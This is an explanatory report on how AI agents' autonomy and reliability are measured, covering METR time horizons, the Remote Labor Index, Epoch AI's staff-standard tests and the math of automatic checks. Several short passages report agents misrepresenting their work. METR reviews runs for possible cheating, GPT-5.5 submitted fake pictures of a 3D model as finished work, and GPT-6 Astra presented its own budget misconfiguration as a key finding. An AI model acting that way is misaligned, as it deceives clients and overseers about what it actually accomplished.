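Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

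*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 50% success rate is far too low for most unattended work, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the time people need. In a simple form, the curve is

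$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, so it is always shorter.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's 2025 time horizon estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These values imply that *b* is about 0.81. Extending the curve gives rough horizons for higher success rates.

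| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 9 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | 30 seconds | Extended curve |

If the ratio between the two horizons is the same for the newest models, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

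The extended curve may overstate GPT-5's 90% horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for models. A 9-minute task would then be almost as hard for GPT-5 as a 25-minute one, so the model's true 90% horizon could be well below 9 minutes.

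In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team could give the agent the tasks it always completes and give people the ones it always fails, but the team would need repeated runs to identify them.

### How firm the horizons are

Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

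The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the times people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if those times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

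METR's tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be graded by a program. The human completion times came from people with no more background than a new hire, and an experienced employee might have been much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was graded as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

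The published figures leave out some failures that an ordinary user would encounter. METR's thousand or so runs for a new model should take about a day, but they usually take at least a week or two because the software that runs the tasks breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people review runs in which the agent may have cheated. Someone who leaves an agent to work overnight has nobody to restart it, and can also run into outages and drops in quality in the model service it calls.

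METR's latest tests include some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, but the staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Paid freelance projects

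The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 fields, including web applications and data analysis but also architecture, animation and audio. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

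The best score was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise came from changes to the test setup rather than to the models. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it found no more problems or the project's budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's tokens cost more.

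US export controls also interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. Even if it had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%. Government restrictions could also interrupt the work of anyone who depends on a single hosted model.

The reviewing agent was useful, but AI graders could not replace human graders. The AI graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. An unattended agent with an AI reviewer could deliver such work as finished.

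A score of 41.3% means that a client would still reject most of the projects. It is also a weak measure of coding in particular, since many of the projects involve design or media. Project length poorly predicted whether an agent could complete the work, so a team can't simply combine these results with METR's time horizons.

### An employer's own standard

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. It graded the results by the criteria its employees have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

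The graders would have rejected or returned all of these results if an employee had submitted them, so a score of 65% doesn't mean the models can do 65% of the work unattended. They may have met the easier criteria and missed the ones that decide whether the work is usable. They generally did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%.

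The finding that no model passed any task depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and it now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining tasks will always make the models look unready.

### Inside the AI companies

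Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure comes from a company with skilled engineers and its own models, and it doesn't measure how often an agent would fail without human help.

How engineers use agents could bias this measure of independence in either direction. They may give agents simple changes and keep the difficult ones, which would make the agents look more independent than they are. They may also step in to save time when an agent would eventually have succeeded, which would make agents look less independent. A change that goes through without human help may still contain mistakes.

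*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied.

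The comparison casts more doubt on using METR's measurements to predict ordinary work than on the measurements themselves. The projected horizons were converted from Epoch's general index of model ability, and the conversion may account for part of the gap. The internal tasks are also messier, and METR had already found that agents succeed less often on messier tasks. For a team that wants to hand over its own work, a horizon based on real tasks is the better guide, provided the team's tasks resemble those of an AI company.

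### Does each factor of ten get harder?

Raising reliability from 90% to 99% means cutting failures tenfold. Gorman (2026) argues in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that this step is as hard as reaching 90%, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again. Gorman, who trains software developers, bases this on experience with software that must not fail, not on measurements of agents.

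Progress on the Remote Labor Index looks much larger when measured by success rate than by failure rate. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best success rate rose more than 16-fold, from 2.5% to 41.3%. Over the same period, the failure rate fell by about 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%.

Even if Gorman is right that each tenfold reduction in failures takes the same effort, agents will not necessarily stop improving. Each percentage point would take more effort than the last, because going from 90% to 99% success gains nine points and going from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.9. But the same effort would continue to reduce failures by the same factor.

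METR's curve allows a rough estimate of how long one such step might take. Once failures are rare, a model with GPT-5's value of *b* needs a horizon about 17 times as long to cut its failures tenfold on the same tasks. That takes about four doublings, or 15 months at the current rate. The estimate from the chains of requests is similar. The rate of first mistakes roughly halved in the four months between the releases of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. If it kept halving every four months, a tenfold reduction would take about 13 months.

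At that pace, going from 3% to the 0.12% in the payment example would take 18 to 21 months. This is only an illustration, since one calculation takes its slope from a 2025 model and the other uses just two models. Princeton's reliability scores have risen much more slowly than accuracy, which is a reason to expect it to take longer.

Forecasts of software ability have recently been more accurate than skeptics might expect, although some have been too low. In early 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered that much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, slightly above the forecast, though on a harder set of tasks.

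### Where a check can replace the reviewer

The case for unattended work doesn't depend on models that rarely make mistakes. An automatic check can stop a mistake before it does any harm, and the agent can then try again. Gorman's own analysis allows for this. Let *C* be the probability that a step contains no error, and *P* the probability that a check catches an error before it affects later work. The chance that a step leaves no uncaught error is then

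$$R = C + (1-C)P.$$

When *C* is 90% and *P* is 95%, *R* is 99.5%. The check cuts uncaught errors from one step in ten to one in 200, without a better model. It also raises the chance of completing 20 such steps without an uncaught error from 12% to 90%.

Longer work is still risky, because even an *R* of 99.9% gives only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without an uncaught error. Gorman doubts that most teams could reach 99.9% or would recover the cost of such good checks, and therefore suspects that keeping a person closely involved is the most economical arrangement.

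The strength of this argument depends on the task. For a small change with a thorough existing test suite, a high *P* does little harm, and a team can reasonably let the agent work alone. The same can be true of moving a program to another language, if the old program's output can be used to check the new one. But when an agent writes its own tests, they may give almost no protection, as the chains of requests showed.

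Limiting the number of steps also helps. A team can let an agent complete one bounded task overnight and review it in the morning, before the next task builds on it. Opening the app may be enough of a check for a prototype, but for a production system the team also needs a way to undo the change, because that lowers *L* even when the check misses something.

Some mistakes are hard for any automatic check to catch. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code would have passed a test of whether it ran, but it took someone who understood the experiment to recognize that the result was wrong.
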